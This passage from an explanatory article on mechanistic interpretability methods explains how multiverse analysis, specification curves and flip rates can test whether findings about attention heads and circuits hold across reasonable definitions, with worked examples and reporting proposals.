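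Mixing the types can hide a real effect. Del Giudice and Gangestad simulated a study of whether inflammation causes depression, with a true direct effect of 0.20. They combined 19 ways of using four blood markers, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers, which made 1,216 specifications. The median effect was 0.01, and only 27% were statistically significant, some positive and some negative. Anyone reading these results as a robustness test would have concluded that there was no reliable effect.

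Controlling for fatigue caused much of the trouble. In the simulation, inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, so holding it constant distorts the relationship between them. Del Giudice and Gangestad then kept only the options they could justify and treated the role of fatigue as uncertain, which left two sets of six specifications. Without fatigue as a control, the effects ranged from 0.14 to 0.16, slightly below 0.20 because the markers were imperfect. With fatigue, they ranged from −0.04 to 0.01. The data could not show which set was right, but the estimated effect depended on whether fatigue was controlled for and hardly at all on the other remaining choices.

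Mixing questions can also make stable findings look fragile. Suppose 50 specifications test where a model first detects a name and all identify early layers, while another 50 test where it selects the answer and all identify late layers. Pooling them gives a flip rate of 51%, even though the specifications for each question all agree. Such mixing may have contributed to the disagreement in Mahale's study, which combined metrics that evaluate circuits in different ways. But it can't fully explain the disagreement, because most pairs of specifications with the same metric still disagreed.

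Near-duplicate specifications can make agreement look stronger than it is. If 90 of 100 specifications differ only in the number of histogram bins and all give the same result, at least 90% will support the same claim, whatever the other ten show.

### Stability across seeds, inputs and models

A finding can survive a change of definition but not a change of prompts, or the reverse. Which kinds of stability it needs depends on how general the claim is:

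| Claim | What it should survive |
|---|---|
| These heads in this model retrieve facts from documents | Other valid definitions and new documents |
| This SAE feature detects French text | Other valid definitions and new texts |
| The model itself represents French along this direction | The same, plus retraining the SAE |
| Training this architecture on this data produces retrieval heads | Other valid definitions, new documents and new model seeds |
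| Language models in general develop retrieval heads | The same, plus other architectures and training data |

A claim about one released model doesn't need to hold in other training runs. Repeating a measurement on many seeds can't correct a flawed definition, because the same flaw may affect every seed. Cronbach and Meehl point out that whether a stable score is encouraging depends on the theory. For example, a head that is supposed to be active on code but dormant on prose should score differently on the two.

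Claims about several models must also specify what the models share. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five possibilities. Components in different models may perform the same function, develop at the same point in training, occupy similar positions, interact with other components in the same way, or correspond to similar regions of weight space. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so failing to find the same function in head 7 of another model is not evidence against any of these.

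Trott tested development and position for 1-back heads, which attend to the token immediately before the current one. The score for a text of n tokens is the average attention from each token to its predecessor:

R = (A(2,1) + A(3,2) + … + A(n,n−1)) / (n − 1)

where A(i,j) is the attention from token i to token j. Trott computed it at 16 points in training for nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In all four sizes, strong 1-back attention tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variance in the highest score in each model. Larger models developed it somewhat earlier and reached higher peaks. The positions of the heads varied considerably more, especially between model sizes.

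Trott also tried dividing 1-back attention by the attention that tokens give themselves. Within each model, this score correlated with the original at 0.68 or higher at the end of training. It gave qualitatively the same results for development but not for position, so the finding about timing is stable across seeds and across these two scores. However, both scores are computed from attention weights, and Trott notes that attention patterns alone cannot establish what the heads do.

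## How to report a mechanistic finding across definitions

A paper that reports a finding under one definition doesn't show whether the finding would change under another reasonable definition. Psychologists faced the same problem in data analysis and developed multiverse analysis and the specification curve, which both report many analyses at once. Both methods work for heads, neurons and circuits with little adaptation.

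### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

*Increasing Transparency* (Steegen et al., 2016) introduced multiverse analysis by redoing a 2013 study, which had found that the link between fertility and religiosity in women depended on whether they were single (p = 0.012 in the first of two samples). To get this result from questionnaires, the original researchers had to decide which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile, how to estimate the date of the next period, who counts as single and whom to exclude. Steegen et al. listed alternatives for each decision, taking them where possible from other papers by the same researchers. This gave 180 combinations for the first sample. They dropped 60 as inconsistent, such as those that excluded women by their reported cycle length but dated their cycles by a computed one. Only 7 of the remaining 120 gave a p-value below 0.05.

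In the second sample, 88 of 210 combinations were significant. A grid of all the p-values showed that the result depended mainly on the definitions of "fertile" and "single". One answer on the questionnaire, "dating or involved with only one partner", could mean either single or in a relationship. A clearer question would have removed the choice of how to define "single" and left 70 combinations. Steegen et al. call this deflating the multiverse, and it is possible in interpretability too. For example, Kadir and Sonntag found that Qwen3-VL-8B takes in image information at the question's tokens, which is a reason to stop choosing its visual heads by their attention from the last token.

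Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson added a graph and a statistical test in *Specification Curve* (working paper 2015, journal article 2020). Their main example was a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, for which they found 1,728 reasonable specifications.

A specification curve has two panels, with one specification at each position along the horizontal axis. The upper panel shows the results from lowest to highest. The lower panel has a row for every option, with a mark wherever a specification used it. Evenly spread marks mean that the option makes little difference, while marks bunched at one end mean that it is associated with low or high results. In the hurricane example, estimates ran from one fewer death to 12 more. Nearly all were positive (1,704), but only 37 were statistically significant. Critics had published four letters disputing choices in the original analysis.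 The curve showed that changing almost any arbitrary choice made the effect non-significant, so readers could judge the finding without settling those disputes.

The lower panel becomes hard to read as the grid grows. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, find it difficult to match results to choices even with 144 specifications. The usual alternative is a density plot, a smooth curve showing how often each result occurs. It stays readable at any size but leaves out the choices, and its peak looks like the most probable answer when it only reflects which options the researchers happened to list. Linde and colleagues instead propose a decision tree pruned to the most influential choices.

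### Building the grid

Researchers should first state the claim and its type, because the type determines what counts as agreement. Two specifications agree on a comparison between models if they rank the same model higher. They agree on where a behaviour is located if they place it in the same group of layers, so researchers have to define those groups in advance. For claims about which heads do a job, agreement is a matter of degree, and researchers can report the overlap between the selected sets alongside the overlap expected by chance.

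The next step is to list the choices and give a source for every option. Kadir and Sonntag took their query types and attention sources from the two published methods they were comparing, so each published setting appears among their twelve definitions. Requiring a source makes it harder to add an option just because it gives a convenient result. Researchers can still leave options out, so *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* recommends asking other experts to supply the list.

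Researchers have to drop combinations that are meaningless or repeat others. For example, a cut-off of 1,000 times the mean attention can never identify a sink in a 64-token text, so researchers should not pair the two. Mahale avoided 5,040 duplicates by not pairing every kind of corrupted prompt with the two ablation methods that don't use corrupted prompts. The duplicates would have given those methods four times their proper weight.

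Removing invalid specifications can change the conclusion as well as the count. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) reanalysed three well-known multiverses, keeping only specifications consistent with an explicit account of what causes what. One finding still looked fragile. The second finding's instability came from specifications that no such account supported, and for the third, the reanalysis reversed the verdict of fragility.

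Researchers should fix the list before they see any results. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest preregistering the whole curve, which commits researchers to a set of analyses. Mahale did so for the circuit study, and also drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome. Steegen et al. point out that preregistering a single specification would not be enough, because an arbitrary choice is still arbitrary when researchers make it early.

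Some specifications will crash or return nothing. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, note that papers using complex computational methods usually leave out such failures, even though the failures show readers where a method stops working. Researchers should report the failures for each option, since an option with many failures contributes little to the pooled result. They can also give limits for the share of specifications that agree. If 13 of 16 working specifications agree and two others failed, the share would have been between 13/18 (72%) and 15/18 (83%) had all 18 worked.

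If the specifications select components, each selected set needs its own random controls, matched for size and layer, because different definitions select heads at different depths. The last step is to break the results down by specification choice.

### An example with 18 specifications

Suppose researchers want to test the claim that model A has more sink heads than model B. They use three thresholds, two text lengths and three ways of combining layers, which makes 18 specifications. These invented figures are A's percentage of sink heads minus B's:

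| Layers | 0.2, 64 tokens | 0.2, 1,024 tokens | 0.3, 64 tokens | 0.3, 1,024 tokens | 0.4, 64 tokens | 0.4, 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | +9 | +7 | +8 | +6 | +6 | +4 |
| Second half of the layers | +12 | +10 | +11 | +8 | +9 | +6 |
| Layer with the most sinks | +2 | +1 | −3 | −4 | −5 | −6 |

A is ahead in 14 of the 18, so the modal share is 0.78. The flip rate is

F = 1 − (14 × 13 + 4 × 3) / (18 × 17) = 0.37

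All four reversals are in the bottom row. To see how much of the disagreement comes from aggregation, the researchers can compare only specifications that share an aggregation. Each row has 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs. All 30 agree in each of the top two rows, while 4 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 14 agree in the bottom row. The flip rate falls to

F = 1 − (30 + 30 + 14) / 90 = 0.18

Standardising the threshold instead would leave it at 0.36. Standardising text length would raise it to 0.39, because pairs that differ only in length always agree here and would no longer count.

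On a specification curve, the six lowest results would all have marks in the row for the layer with the most sinks. A decision tree would need only two splits, first on the aggregation and then on the threshold. When the aggregation uses the layer with the most sinks, A is ahead at a threshold of 0.2 and B is ahead at 0.3 and 0.4. A is ahead at every threshold under the other two aggregations.

The researchers could write, "Model A's percentage of sink heads is 4 to 12 points higher than model B's in all 12 specifications that measure it across all layers or across the second half of the layers. In the layer with the most sinks, A leads by 1 to 2 points at a threshold of 0.2, and B leads by 3 to 6 points at higher thresholds." They should not write that the finding is "78% robust", because that figure hides which definitions reverse the result. They should also repeat the measurement on new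 texts, since leads of 1 or 2 points may be noise.

They can keep the original claim if they specified beforehand that it was about the model as a whole. The bottom row is then relevant to a different question and suggests a separate finding, that B's sinks are more concentrated in one layer. If they instead listed the three aggregations as equivalent, they should give up the unqualified claim.

### Why counting specifications is not a test

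All 18 results come from the same two models and the same texts, so an unusual feature of the texts could affect every one of them. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the results as independent coin tosses, for which 14 or more would land the same way only 3% of the time.

Simonsohn and colleagues show that agreement across specifications can mislead, using an experiment in which researchers sent employers fictitious CVs. Applicants with distinctively Black names received fewer calls in all 90 specifications. To find out how surprising this was, Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the CVs 500 times, which removed any real effect, and reran all 90 specifications each time. All 90 agreed in direction in about a quarter of the shuffled datasets (the reported p-value is 0.125 because it counts ties as half), so unanimity was weak evidence by itself. The finding was convincing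 because 85 of the 90 were also individually significant, which almost never happened by chance.

The hurricane finding failed the same test. In the real data, 37 specifications were significant, but 425 of 500 shuffled datasets had at least that many, which gave a p-value of 0.85.

Interpretability researchers can extend Bayram's test of retrieval heads' query weights in the same way. They would shuffle the heads within each layer, as Bayram did, but use each shuffle to recalculate the difference under every definition, so that sets that overlap in the real data still overlap in the shuffled data. If the difference is positive under 16 of 18 definitions, the p-value is the share of shuffles in which it is positive under at least 16. This kind of shuffling can't test the sink example because it has only two models, but resampling the texts and recalculating all 18 differences would show how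 much each one varies.

Pooled figures are also misleading when specifications select sets of different sizes. Suppose two definitions of a retrieval head each have a strict cut-off that selects 20 heads and a loose one that selects 200. When the sets are the same size, the two definitions have an overlap of 0.6. But the overlap between a set of 20 and a set of 200 can't exceed 0.1, and four of the six possible pairs combine a small set with a large one. The average over all six is at most (2 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.1) / 6 = 0.27, so the definitions appear to disagree far more than they do. Mahale, whose pooled results changed considerably once circuit size was fixed, recommends giving the figures for each size alongside every pooled figure.

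The breakdown by choice should use the outcome the claim is about. In Mahale's data, the metric accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in circuit size, yet it affected the written claims more than any other choice. A standards body that looked only at circuit size would have standardised the ablation method and left most of the contradictory claims in place.

### Reducing the cost

Adding one choice with three options triples the number of specifications in a grid, but many of the extra ones take almost no extra compute because researchers can calculate them from saved results. Mahale's 15,840 specifications needed only 1,320 runs of circuit discovery, because all 12 combinations of four metrics and three size thresholds used the same edge scores from each run.

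The sink example needs even less, because the thresholds and layer aggregations all use the same attention weights. In a causal language model, later tokens don't affect earlier ones, so the first 64 tokens of a 1,024-token text have the same attention weights as they would alone. One pass per model over the longer texts is therefore enough for all 18 specifications. In a model with 1,024 heads, saving every attention weight would take about 2 gigabytes per text at two bytes each, but saving only the weights on the first token takes about 2 megabytes. Ablations take more computation, because each new set of heads requires running the model again.

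When a grid is too large to run in full, researchers can run a random sample of it. If the true modal share is 41%, the estimate from a sample of 400 specifications would usually be within 5 percentage points of it. This is accurate enough for the overall share, but breaking the sample down by two or three choices at once would leave few specifications in each group.

Varying one choice at a time requires even fewer specifications, and 26 would cover every option in Mahale's original grid of 18,480. But this can miss effects that depend on a combination of choices. If the researchers in the sink example start from all layers, a threshold of 0.2 and 64 tokens, and change one choice at a time, they get six specifications. A is ahead in all six, so the researchers miss all four reversals, which occur only when the threshold and the aggregation both change. Kadir and Sonntag found such an effect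 in their visual heads. Switching from ordinal to referring questions raised the masking score when they read attention from the question's tokens, but hardly changed it when they read attention from the last token.

*Making Uncertainty Visible* recommends a "mini-multiverse", a grid limited to the most important combinations. Researchers can also influence the result by choosing which combinations to include, so Linde and colleagues advise preregistering them.

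### Multiverses built by AI agents

AI agents have made large grids much cheaper to run. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) used agents to test ten published studies in management, finance and economics. One agent listed the possible choices, a second rejected invalid options before anyone had seen an estimate, a third ran the remaining grid and a fourth checked the code. Each paper took hours and cost tens of dollars. The share of valid specifications that kept the direction of a published result ranged from 22% to 100%. In three papers, the second agent rejected the choice behind the main published result.

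Agents may still list too few alternatives. In a pilot, Gao and Xiao had 150 agents independently analyse the same stock-market data. The agents disagreed much as human analysts do, but they covered a narrower range of methods, and different models preferred different measures. Written reviews by other agents hardly changed the spread of results. Showing the agents five highly rated reports reduced it sharply, mainly because they copied the reports. Agents can therefore agree closely because they share habits, so a researcher who uses them to list definitions should use several models and add options from the literature. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) recommends that papers disclose the exact prompts given to AI analysts, as they would data and code.

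Agents already do this kind of work in interpretability. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) describes a system that forms hypotheses about a model's mechanisms, runs experiments and checks whether supported conclusions hold with other methods, datasets or models. If a conclusion fails, the system revises the hypothesis or experiment and tries again until a conclusion holds or its budget runs out. The check is valuable, but a conclusion that passes on the fifth attempt has weaker support than one that passes on the first. The system saves its revisions, so researchers who use it could also report the failed attempts.

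Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agentic Path Maps* that making multiverse analyses easier to run also makes it easier to search for a desired result, and that too many poorly justified alternatives can hide a real effect. In 2025, Ganslmeier and Vlandas ran 3.6 billion specifications and concluded that political science findings are not robust. As *IPMAN* recounts, a critic replied that many of the specifications were unjustified, and the findings looked more stable without most of them.

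Padding the grid can raise or lower the modal share. In the sink example, suppose the researchers add seven thresholds from 0.13 to 0.19, and A is ahead at all of them. The grid grows to 60 specifications with the same four reversals, and the modal share rises from 78% to 93%. A critic could instead add three more ways of measuring the most sink-heavy layers, each with four reversals, which would make 36 specifications and lower the modal share to 56%. The breakdown by choice would show the same pattern as before in both cases, which is another reason not to rely on one percentage.

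### Proposals for reporting and auditing

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose that papers making causal claims state the assumptions behind them, test at least one and explain what would follow if it were false. Researchers who swap one component's activation, for example, usually assume that this doesn't switch on a dormant route elsewhere in the model. Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as causal evidence.

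Lin and Liu also report that none of 30 papers in a second audit had such a section, but the coders read only titles and abstracts, so they couldn't check the rest of each paper. The coders agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that current papers state their assumptions unclearly, though the coding rules may have been unclear too.

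In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results at any time after a paper appears. Practices that prove useful there, such as testing activation patching on several sets of prompts, would become guidelines. Lan and colleagues stress that passing a checklist shouldn't count as proof of correctness. Barez and colleagues propose something broader, a common framework with five dimensions for evaluating mechanistic claims.

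Kadir and Sonntag make more specific recommendations. They ask researchers to state the attention source, query and images used to find visual heads, to try several set sizes, and to compare each set with many random sets. The random sets should match the selected heads in both layer and total attention to the image. Of these proposals, only Mahale's rule for filing explanations requires a full multiverse.

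| Proposal | What authors would report | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and Liu | Whether a claim is causal, and the assumptions it needs | A count that changes with the threshold |
| Lan and colleagues | What current guidelines require, alongside a public record of later checks | Problems that no guideline covers yet |
| Kadir and Sonntag | How they found the heads, and how these compare with matched random sets | Choices outside the attention score |
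| Mahale | Every setting, the modal share, the flip rate and the discards | A padded grid or a vague claim |

The proposals mostly complement each other. Under Lin and Liu's, researchers would have to say why an ablation supports a claim about function, which they can't establish by adding more specifications. Mahale's proposal would reveal when a claim changes with the ablation method, something a list of assumptions might not show.

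### A minimum report

Readers can benefit from seeing even a few alternative analyses. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed 48 people data analyses by an AI agent. Those who saw several analyses relied less on an extreme result than those who saw only one, and showing nine instead of three added little. Participants rarely thought of specific alternatives themselves, so authors should include some in the paper.

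A paper that can't afford a full grid could report the following:

1. The claim, worded to include the definition it depends on.
2. The unit, score, inputs, token positions, threshold, aggregation and intervention, with a source or reason for each.
3. The score of every component, including those below the threshold, so that others can apply a different cut-off.
4. Results for the two choices most likely to matter, in every combination, with a note of when the authors chose them.
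5. A repeat on new inputs under the original definition, to show how much the result varies by chance.
6. At least 20 matched random sets for any claim that selected components are special.
7. Any specification that failed or that the authors ran and left out.

For models A and B, the fourth item could report the difference under two thresholds (0.2 and 0.4) and two aggregations (all layers and the layer with the most sinks) on 64-token texts. The four differences would be +9, +6, +2 and −5. Computing them takes only one short run per model, and they show that the claim fails when the stricter threshold is applied to the layer with the most sinks.
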